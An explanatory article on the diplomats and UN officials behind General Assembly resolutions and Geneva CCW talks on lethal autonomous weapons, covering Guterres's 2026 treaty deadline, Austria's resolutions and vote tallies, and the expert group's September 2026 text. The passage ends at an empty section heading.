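# Diplomats and officials behind the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

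## The weapons, the two UN forums and Guterres's 2026 deadline

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, usually calling them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). In Geneva, a group of government experts works on the elements of a possible agreement, but any participating state can block its adoption. In New York, the General Assembly has voted each year since 2023 on an Austrian-led resolution about the weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but no such treaty exists. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 could not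 even agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

### What the weapons are and what states disagree about

A small explosive drone is remote-controlled if an operator flies it along a road, watches the video feed and picks out a truck to hit. The same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if it is given software that recognises military trucks, then sent to circle over ten kilometres of road for an hour and dive on the first match. A person still chooses the road, the hour and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular truck or checks who is standing next to it.

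Whether armies already use such weapons depends on how strictly one reads the definition, and states have not agreed on one, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). The news site Semafor treats fully autonomous weapons as already in use and points to reports that Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of the law of armed conflict, are more cautious. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the ICRC's view that autonomous weapons are in use, but that there is no confirmed case of a fully autonomous one being aimed directly at people. A drone described as "AI-powered" may still fall outside the definition, because on some drones the software only steers the last stretch of flight toward a target that an operator has already picked.

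The dispute at the UN is mostly about law. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, already binds whoever launches the drone. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions beforehand, and call off a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. These rules apply to every weapon, so a government can reasonably hold that they cover autonomous ones and that a new treaty would add little. In 2021 the United States also pointed out that such weapons might hit targets more precisely than humans do, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *UN Chief Urges Action on ‘Killer Robots’ as Geneva Talks Open*. Semafor mentions a roboticist who argues that they would kill more selectively than frightened soldiers.

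The legal case for new rules also starts from humanitarian law. In their October 2023 joint call, Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric accepted that this law restricts the use of all weapons, but objected that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply. In the truck example, states could disagree about whether a commander can weigh civilian harm against military gain without knowing where or when the strike will happen. One army may accept a drone that circles for an hour, another may accept one that circles for a week, and existing law sets no limit in hours or kilometres that would prove either wrong. This argument is narrower than the moral objection to killing by machine, and harder to rebut by pointing to existing law, since the disagreement is over what that law requires. It doesn't show that the remedy has to be a treaty, though.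 A policy report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) lists political commitments and other governance frameworks alongside legally binding rules as options for states.

Hardly anyone proposes to outlaw everything that fits the definition. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles fits it, and navies have relied on such guns for decades. The main proposal is therefore a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Under regulation, an army could keep the truck-hunting drone but might have to limit where it flies, how long it flies and what it targets, and ensure that someone can call it back. Much of the difficulty is deciding where to draw the line between the tiers, and Guterres himself has drawn it in more than one place.

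### Two forums, two decision rules

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. It had 125 parties at the time of the 2021 talks and now has 128, according to Asharq Al-Awsat and Ziegler. The parties include the United States, China and Israel. They hold a Review Conference every five years, and the fifth set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which does the detailed work. The *Final report* (2025) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes this group as "open-ended", which in UN usage means that any party may take part.

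The CCW works by consensus, meaning its parties adopt a text only if nobody objects. The rule covers the expert group's reports, the mandate that sets out what the group must produce, any decision to open negotiations, and any protocol that results. A single government that wants no new law can therefore stop the process at any of these points. But consensus also keeps the main military powers in the talks. If they accepted a protocol, it would cover many of the armies most likely to field the weapons, unlike a treaty joined only by governments that already want one.

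The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, on which every member also sits. If a majority there approves it, the full Assembly votes on it in plenary. No state has a veto. A resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, so even a government that voted for it has no legal duty to follow it. The Assembly can also request reports, call meetings and launch treaty negotiations. It can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after a conference that required consensus had failed to adopt it. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

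About a third of UN members are outside the CCW, and campaigners have stressed this. WILPF UK (2023), the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that the CCW and other venues limit which states can take part, whereas states from every region can contribute in the Assembly. The difference in voting rules probably matters more. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument. That many votes would easily pass a resolution in the Assembly in New York, but in the CCW in Geneva a single party's objection can block a decision.

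### What Guterres asked for, from 2018 to 2026

Campaigners pressed Guterres to call for a ban from the time he took office at the start of 2017, and he eventually did so, in stages. In May 2018, presenting his disarmament agenda at the University of Geneva, he offered to support states in creating "legally binding arrangements" to keep human beings in control of the use of force, according to UNA-UK (2018), the United Nations Association in Britain. In his *Address to the General Assembly* on 25 September, Guterres (2018) called the prospect of machines with the discretion to take human life "morally repugnant". He welcomed ten possible guiding principles that the Geneva experts had drawn up the month before and said that more work would be needed, but he did not ask for a ban in that passage.

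Six weeks later, Guterres called for a ban, telling technology entrepreneurs at the Web Summit in Lisbon that such machines "should be banned by international law" (*Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*). He has used the same three-part formula (politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, to be banned) ever since. He sent it to the expert group in March 2019, along with the claim that no country or armed force was in favour of fully autonomous weapons, according to UN News' *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN chief* (2019). About a minute after calling for the ban in Lisbon, Guterres told the same audience that treaties are poorly suited to fast-changing technology, because by the time states have negotiated and ratified one, "everything is already very different". That remark is in tension with his call for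 a ban, though he allowed that some areas do need international law, and presumably had weapons in mind.

Guterres asked for less in December 2021, when he encouraged the parties at the CCW's Review Conference to agree on a plan for restrictions on "certain types of autonomous weapons". The CCW works by consensus, and its parties might conceivably have accepted this more limited request.

The deadline dates from July 2023, when the United Nations published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief with Guterres's proposals on subjects from nuclear weapons to peacekeeping. It recommends that states conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "by 2026". The brief does not explain the choice of year, but the next CCW Review Conference and the end of Guterres's term were both due in 2026. States had not voted on the deadline, and Guterres presented his recommendations only "for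 the consideration of Member States". The UN Secretariat had consulted widely on the brief as a whole, receiving written submissions from 33 individual governments, and 70 states had made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the 2022 General Assembly.

Guterres recommended that states prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and that they regulate all other autonomous weapons. Read strictly, the "and" limits the ban to weapons that meet both conditions. Any use of a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already unlawful, so a government content with existing law could accept the ban while giving up little. The paragraph just above the recommendation is much broader. There Guterres wants international law to prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement,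 whether or not they could comply with humanitarian law.

In October 2023 Guterres repeated the deadline in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, calling on world leaders to launch negotiations and conclude them by 2026. They again said that the law should prohibit machines that take lives without human involvement, and they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". But their detailed proposal used a different criterion for the ban, which was to cover autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For all other types they wanted limits on where, when and for how long an army uses them, on the kinds of target and on the scale of force. They also wanted humans to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

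Their example of an unpredictable weapon was one controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This description is imprecise. Engineers train such software on examples instead of writing out its rules, but they can freeze it before anyone deploys it and test how often it errs, though never exhaustively. Taken literally, the example would also move the drone over the road from the regulated tier to the banned one, because software that recognises trucks from the air almost certainly comes from machine learning. Most of the autonomous weapons that armies are now likely to build would move with it.

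On 12 May 2025, in a video message to informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, Guterres reiterated his call for a binding instrument by 2026. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records his remarks of 6 July 2026, when he opened a UN conference on the governance of civilian AI and digressed to call lethal autonomous weapons "killer robots" that international law must ban. Headlines about a "global ban" come from remarks like these. He was speaking of machines that kill "without human control and judgment", and his written proposals have always allowed for other autonomous weapons under regulation.

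Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, four months before the deadline. They wrote that the gap between technology and regulation had widened since 2023 and that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans. They still wanted a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer listed what each should cover. ABC News noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that they stopped short of a blanket ban. The larger change was in the timetable. In 2023 they had asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. Now, without acknowledging the change, they wrote that negotiations "must begin now", and they named the CCW's Review Conference in November as the clearest path to a decision to negotiate.

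### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Guterres could set a date but could not enforce it. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can appeal to governments in public, bring them together, report to them when they ask, and offer his "good offices", meaning quiet help between parties who disagree. In *A New Agenda for Peace* he said that his good offices were available for disarmament as well. He has no vote in either forum and no seat as a negotiating party, and he cannot overrule an objection in Geneva. He acknowledged in the same brief that member states have "the primary responsibility and more capacities than any other actor".

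After the Assembly requested a report in resolution 78/241 of December 2023, Guterres gathered the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations and published a summary in August 2024. Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* quotes his finding of "widespread recognition" that human control is essential for accountability. A report like this records national positions side by side, including those of governments outside the CCW, but does not commit any government to action.

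Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, is the senior official responsible for this work under Guterres. She has argued publicly for new international governance of emerging military technologies, and she heads the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which provides administrative support for the meetings. For the CCW's annual meeting in 2025, the convention's Implementation Support Unit sent delegations a note on how to attend, and the papers that UNODA lists for that meeting include cost estimates for the expert group's 2026 sessions and for the Review Conference. The office also publicly supports the Secretary-General's campaign, though governments decide the wording of any treaty. When a UN spokesperson read out the August 2026 appeal in Geneva, the head of the office's Geneva branch, Mélanie Régimbal, was on the podium beside an ICRC official, according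 to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* (2026).

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December he still had no successor to set the office's position on autonomous weapons after him. The General Assembly appoints a Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. ABC News reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that the Council had held ten straw polls without settling on any of eight candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the tenth poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, each of which can veto a candidate. Some diplomats expect a caretaker from among the current under-secretaries-general. The United States and Russia, two of the five permanent members, are both reluctant to accept a binding agreement on the weapons, according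 to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

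## Austria, Alexander Kmentt and the four resolutions

Guterres could ask for a treaty, but only a government can submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly. Austria has submitted one on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt as a key figure in the deliberations on the second draft. Kmentt was then director of disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation at the foreign ministry. As of August 2026, he was Austria's Permanent Representative (ambassador) to the UN in Geneva, where the CCW meets.

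### From nuclear weapons to autonomous ones

Kmentt is a career diplomat known for his work on nuclear disarmament. He helped design the "humanitarian initiative", a campaign by non-nuclear states in the 2010s that shifted the debate from deterrence to the effects of a nuclear explosion on people. The campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a conference convened by the General Assembly adopted by vote in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

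Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, published by the international law blog Opinio Juris, praised the text under discussion in the Geneva expert group. He hoped that it would become the basis for negotiations, and that the CCW's Review Conference in November would decide on the way forward. In the remarks, which he prepared for a security meeting of Southeast Asian states and their partners in April 2026, he did not argue for leaving the forum where the military powers can block a text, writing a treaty in the Assembly, and accepting that those powers will stay out. Austria has done this before, so it is natural to suspect that it wants to do so again. In his account, though, the Assembly's role was to push the Geneva talks forward and to cover what they leave out.

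Austria reused one method from the nuclear campaign by hosting a large conference in Vienna. "Humanity at the Crossroads", held on 29 and 30 April 2024, was about autonomous weapons and how to regulate them. In its submission to the Secretary-General, Austria reported more than 1,000 participants from governments, the UN, the ICRC, technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Delegations came from 144 states, more than the CCW has parties. The conference took place between the first and second resolutions, while Guterres was collecting governments' views for his report.

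### Kmentt's case for a second forum

Kmentt told the April 2026 meeting that "one single forum is not enough" and gave several reasons, some of them about subject matter. The expert group works under a treaty about the conduct of war, so it concentrates on international humanitarian law. In his view this leaves out the effects on peace and security, the spread of the weapons, and other bodies of law such as human rights and international criminal law. He pointed out that autonomous weapons will also appear outside military operations, and that many of their components have civilian uses. If a police force or a border guard bought the truck-hunting drone and set it to look for people, human rights law would govern most of what it did, and a CCW protocol might not cover it.

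Kmentt's other main reason is that CCW membership is patchy, particularly in Southeast Asia, and some member governments cannot afford to follow the talks in Geneva. Few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but Kmentt expects manufacturers to sell them at fairly low prices, so that they spread easily, including to armed groups. A government with no drone industry may therefore face these weapons without having had a say in the rules. He said the Assembly resolutions "democratize" the discussion.

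He also wanted the resolutions to put pressure on the expert group. He said they had set out "clear expectations" of the group, which was close to finishing after ten years of discussion, with only a few countries still hesitant. This argument is weaker than the other two because the group decides by consensus. A large vote in New York shows the hesitant governments how isolated they are, but any one of them can still block an agreement.

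### How a draft becomes a resolution

In 2025 the sponsors took five weeks to go from consultations on a draft to a committee vote. *PM Austria* (2025), an entry in the UN's meetings calendar, lists informal consultations held by the Austrian mission on 2 October at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Sponsors use such meetings to hear objections while they can still change the wording. The First Committee sits in New York, but many diplomats who follow the CCW work in Geneva. For the first resolution, in 2023, the sponsors consulted in both cities, according to Stop Killer Robots.

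Austria and 20 other states then submitted the draft, which the UN issued on 14 October as L.41. Ten days later Caroline Wörgötter, an Austrian diplomat with the rank of minister plenipotentiary, introduced it to the committee on behalf of the sponsors, by then 22. In the same statement, Austria (2025) called for a legal framework "with clear red lines", which goes further than anything in the draft.

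Other governments can add their names until the vote. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records that the list had grown to 31 by the time the committee acted. The ten states that tabled the first resolution with Austria also sponsored the next two drafts: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Norway, Croatia and Cyprus signed in 2024 but not in 2025, when Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela joined. No permanent member of the Security Council sponsored the 2024 or the 2025 draft.

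The committee voted on 6 November 2025. Any state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, which lets it object to that paragraph without opposing the whole text. After requests from the United States, Iran and Russia, the committee held eleven such votes before voting on the whole draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The paragraph that mentions future negotiations drew the most opposition, with 135 in favour, 5 against and 13 abstaining. A paragraph noting Guterres's calls for a binding instrument passed by 135 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. No state asked for a separate vote on the paragraph stressing the role of humans in the use of force. The draft as a whole passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

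In plenary, governments repeated all eleven paragraph votes, with much the same results, and adopted the draft as resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The last paragraph, which four states had voted against, put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the next session, so Austria could submit a fourth draft then.

### What the Assembly asked for each year

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) |
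|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | The Secretary-General should collect views and write a report | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Two days of open consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | CCW parties should work to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026 the committee voted on the fourth draft, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

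Support for the resolutions was very broad from the start and has hardly changed. In each of the six votes in the table, between 90 and 93 per cent of those voting were in favour. The number of votes in favour has varied largely with turnout. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch hailed the 166 votes of December 2024 as a record, but more delegations voted that day than in the other two plenary votes, and the share in favour, about 90 per cent, was the lowest of the three. Turnout also explains the low figure of 152 in 2023, when the Assembly voted at a resumed meeting on 22 December and ten fewer states voted than in committee.

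In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular" through the expert group. It asked Guterres to report on states' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to invite contributions from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. The resolution does not mention a treaty or negotiations. It acknowledges Guterres's *A New Agenda for Peace* without repeating what he recommended there, and it accepts that new technology could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

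A year later the Assembly did refer to the treaty, in the preamble. It noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument, and the two-tier approach he favoured. The Assembly did not endorse those calls by noting them, and it then decided only to hold consultations.

In 2025 the Assembly strengthened its text in some ways and weakened it in others. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft that became resolution 80/57, put the word "negotiations" into an operative paragraph, one of the numbered paragraphs at the end in which the Assembly states what it wants done. It called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements that the expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". It also added international criminal law, one of the subjects that Kmentt says the Geneva talks neglect, to the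 list of applicable law. But the preamble now had Guterres calling on states to "commence" negotiations, whereas the year before he had wanted them urgently concluded, and it added his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. The negotiations were plainly meant to take place within the CCW, and for New York the Assembly encouraged only "further exchanges".

### The report and the New York consultations

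The first resolution led to Guterres's report of August 2024. Seventy-three states submitted views for it, fewer than half the number that had voted for the resolution. According to Klare, many of the governments and organisations that replied were frustrated that the expert group had made so little progress in years of talks. There was also concern that the group had not dealt properly with the ethics of letting machines take human lives. Both complaints helped the sponsors' case for a second forum, and their next draft asked for a meeting to discuss the report.

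That meeting took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. The Assembly had opened it to all member and observer states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and companies. It wanted them to discuss proposals and issues that the expert group had not covered in detail. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) named ethics and human rights as the obvious topics. The mandate was to "further the international community's understanding", so the delegations had no text to negotiate or decisions to make.

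The programme also included a briefing by the expert group's Dutch chair, Ambassador in den Bosch. Austria (2025) thanked him and described the New York discussion as a "bridge" to the work in Geneva, which states could take part in by joining the CCW or attending as observers. So Austria was using the consultations partly to recruit states to the Geneva talks. Kmentt later said that the consultations had also helped the chair, because he heard a more diverse range of views than he would have in Geneva.

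Stop Killer Robots put attendance at 96 states, about half the UN's members and well below both the 128 parties to the CCW and the 144 states that had sent delegations to Vienna a year earlier. Kmentt's claim about democratising the debate depends most on how many of the 96 came from outside the CCW, which the figure does not show. The turnout suggests that opening the meeting to all states was not enough to bring every government in. Small missions may not have thought two days of talks with no decision at the end were worth their time.

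After the consultations, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and to prepare a more ambitious resolution that would set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The resolution that followed did neither. The campaign complained that the phrase "further exchanges" left their form and purpose unspecified.

### Too modest, or modest on purpose

Campaigners had made a similar complaint the year before. Stop Killer Robots called the 2024 text a "small step" and said it was extremely disappointing that it did not reflect most states' wish to start treaty negotiations. The group blamed a few heavily militarised states for demanding changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope. It concluded that the subject belongs in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

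Kmentt agreed with part of this. He told Klare he regretted that the final text authorised only two days of consultations and did not focus more explicitly on regulation. He supported it anyway because he thought the issue had to rise much higher on the political agenda. He said the expert group must move to negotiations on a binding instrument as soon as possible, but that supporters also had to build momentum in other forums, including the Assembly.

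The sponsors answered the campaigners through the wording of the text, under which the 2024 consultations were to be held "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate and in a way that supported it. Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that the main sponsors had gone to some lengths to word it this way. They had a practical reason to do so, because if the Assembly's work in New York had looked like a rival to the Geneva talks, a government that disliked those talks could have cited it as grounds for delaying them.

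Still, the militarised states had no veto in New York and could not have imposed their changes, so the sponsors must have accepted them, presumably to keep more governments on board. Votes on the nuclear ban treaty give a rough idea of how much support a bolder text might have lost. The Assembly's yearly resolution in support of that treaty passed in 2025 by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. The comparison is imperfect, because many of those 45 governments rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and have no similar stake in autonomous ones. But a resolution that opened treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons would very likely have passed too, with a smaller majority than Austria's resolutions received. Whether the larger majority was worth the weaker text depends on whether it changed any government's position in Geneva.

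### Support at home

Kmentt and Wörgötter have had a secure mandate from Vienna. The Geneva conference ended with an agreement to draft an instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. Nine days later, on 30 November 2026, the foreign affairs committee of Austria's lower house discussed autonomous weapons. All the parties voted for a motion by the three in government, the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS, according to the parliamentary press release *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (APA-OTS, 2026).

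In the motion, the committee asks Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger to keep working, above all at the UN, for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that leave humans no control over critical functions such as choosing targets and using force. It asks for an international legal framework for all other autonomous weapons. This is the two-tier approach again, but the ban depends only on human control, while Guterres's 2023 recommendation also considered whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law. The committee also wants EU states to adopt a common position.

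Meinl-Reisinger told the committee that she already regards the issue as a core theme of Austrian foreign policy. She worried that AI in weapons leaves unclear who is responsible for a military operation. A member of the far-right FPÖ, the largest opposition party, wanted Austria to make the ban one of a few priorities in the UN Security Council. Because the FPÖ and the Greens both support the policy, a change of government would probably not end it.

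The parties disagreed about whether Austria should bind itself first. The Greens proposed a national law against fully autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and that select and attack human targets on their own. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP said her party shared practically all the Greens' core demands but had reservations about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that Austria needed a ban at home to argue credibly for one abroad. He said that, as far as he could tell, the resistance came from a single section of the defence ministry.

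## The expert group's chairs and the November 2026 conference

Austria and its co-sponsors left the drafting of any instrument to the expert group in Geneva. The group's chair, a diplomat from one of the CCW's parties, drafts the text but has no more power than anyone else to overrule an objection. Six people have chaired the group since it first met in 2017. The latest, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, led it to agree on a common text in September 2026. Eleven weeks later, the CCW's Review Conference decided what to do next.

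### What a chair can do

Under consensus, a chair cannot settle a dispute by calling a vote, so most of the chair's influence comes from writing the drafts. When delegations propose competing wordings, the chair chooses one for the next draft or writes a compromise. A government that dislikes the result can still block it at the end, but until then it has to argue against a text that others may already have accepted.

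In den Bosch also decided how the group spent its time. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that he planned to start the March 2026 session on the text itself, with no general debate, and urged delegations to look for solutions instead of raising new ideas or objections. Between sessions he held informal consultations, which let governments give up positions in private. He held one of them online with campaigners and states outside the CCW.

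The chair also drafts the group's report. In March 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told delegations that he did not envisage any recommendations about what should follow the group's last session. He wanted to leave that to the Review Conference, and this kept the argument over a treaty from taking up the time the group needed for its text. The final report did contain two recommendations, but neither was for or against a treaty.

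### Six chairs and eleven principles

| Chair | Country | Years | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amandeep Singh Gill | India | 2017–2018 | Ten possible guiding principles |
| Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski | North Macedonia | 2019 | Eleven guiding principles |
| Jānis Kārkliņš | Latvia | 2020 | A paper on common ground in states' comments on the principles |
| Marc Pecsteen | Belgium | 2021 | Draft recommendations that the group could not agree on |
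| Flávio Damico | Brazil | 2022–2023 | A 2023 report outlining prohibitions and limits |
| Robert in den Bosch | Netherlands | 2024–2026 | The rolling text and the final report of September 2026 |

Gill, who later became Guterres's technology envoy, took over a subject that diplomats had discussed at three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In August 2018, his group listed ten possible guiding principles. It added one more under Gjorgjinski, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019.

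The principles are general and not legally binding. Under them, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons for legality. Peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered. If the truck-hunting drone hit a school bus, the principles would hold someone responsible, but they don't limit how long the drone may circle or what it may look for.

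The next two chairs achieved less. Kārkliņš led the group during the pandemic, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* records that Pecsteen presented its report to the previous Review Conference in December 2021 without agreed conclusions on substance. Damico made more progress. In the 2023 report, the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that they should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration and area of operation of others. This was an early form of the two-tier approach, though still only in a report.

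### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between, so a government that opposed a treaty could work on the elements without conceding anything about their legal force. Reaching Critical Will complained at the time that the mandate's caveats gave only "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". This criticism was too harsh about the drafting, which did produce a text, but Reaching Critical Will was right that agreement on elements need not lead to negotiations.

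In den Bosch used the first session of 2024 to collect proposals and then combined them into a draft, known as the rolling text, which he put to the second session. The group worked on it for two and a half years, within 30 formal meeting days. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024 and further revisions in March, May and September 2025. UNODA lists two more, from December 2025 and June 2026, followed by draft reports in July and September.

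He divided the text into five "boxes". Box I characterised the weapons, Box II covered existing humanitarian law, Box III covered obligations specific to autonomous weapons, and Boxes IV and V covered ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes continuing arguments over the definition and human control.

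#### Definition

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in any of those tasks. In den Bosch had restored the word "identify", and some observers worried that this would narrow the definition. A drone that selects and attacks a truck by itself might fall outside it if a person or another system had identified the truck first. He added a subparagraph to address this, but the critics told him it was inadequate.

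On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report, he read an interpretation of the definition into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" governed the whole definition, and that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function mattered. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to define the weapons by purpose or function. This closes a loophole, since a manufacturer could otherwise sell a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself as one meant for remote control.

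He also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the text means targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone sent against one convoy that a commander has already found would therefore apparently fall outside the definition, while a drone that chooses among all the military trucks on a road would fall inside it. The distinction could be hard to apply, because the convoy may split up or mix with other traffic before the drone arrives. A chair's statement for the record is also weaker than the agreed text, so a government could still dispute his reading.

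#### Prohibitions

The prohibitions in the draft were based largely on existing humanitarian law. Acheson reports that in January 2026 some observers objected to an exception that let states develop and acquire prohibited systems for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch had taken the exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. The critics replied that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations, and that it made little sense to let armies keep weapons that humanitarian law already forbids.

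Before the last session, the ICRC wanted states to keep the prohibitions in four paragraphs of the July draft, according to its working paper (ICRC, 2026). In an accompanying article (ICRC, 2026), it also asked that any future treaty ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It wanted the treaty to limit these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out an ordinary house that soldiers are using. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also criticised states for not having addressed weapons that target people, which matter most to the moral case against autonomous killing.

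#### Human control

For much of the process, the draft's main phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the December 2025 version, in den Bosch moved it from the box on existing law to the box on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made it look more like a new requirement, the point on which governments differed. At the March 2026 session, the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

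By September, delegates from the United States and Türkiye were referring to "control and human judgment". With the words in this order, "human" describes the judgment but no longer clearly describes the control. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control and judgment either directly or indirectly, and Türkiye stated for the record that the text did not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. On that reading, a commander who chose the road, the hour and the kind of target might have exercised enough control over the truck-hunting drone before it took off.

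### The agreement of September 2026

On the evening of Friday 4 September, when the group had run out of scheduled time, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting finish late without formally missing its deadline. He later gave Friday as the date of adoption, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it.

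The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, and delegates described what had been given up to reach agreement. According to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate called it "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

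France named several gaps, including legal reviews for modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. If an army reviewed a drone in January and loaded retrained software in June that mistook buses for trucks more often, the agreed elements would not settle whether the drone needed a second review. The United States also listed the review of modified systems as unfinished, but attributed this to a lack of time. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

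Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording how it understood the text. Its delegate said that the word "must" reflected only a state's existing obligations and that the elements created no new ones. She added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The group could adopt the paragraphs because it did not have to decide whether they were the first draft of a treaty, as Austria could read them, or a summary of existing law, as Türkiye could.

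Even so, the definition was an advance, because it at least gives future negotiators a common description of what they are negotiating about. The US delegate said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us" and also credited the group with progress on human judgment. The report recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of an instrument, and that it decide by consensus how the group's work might continue.

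### Rival plans for the Review Conference

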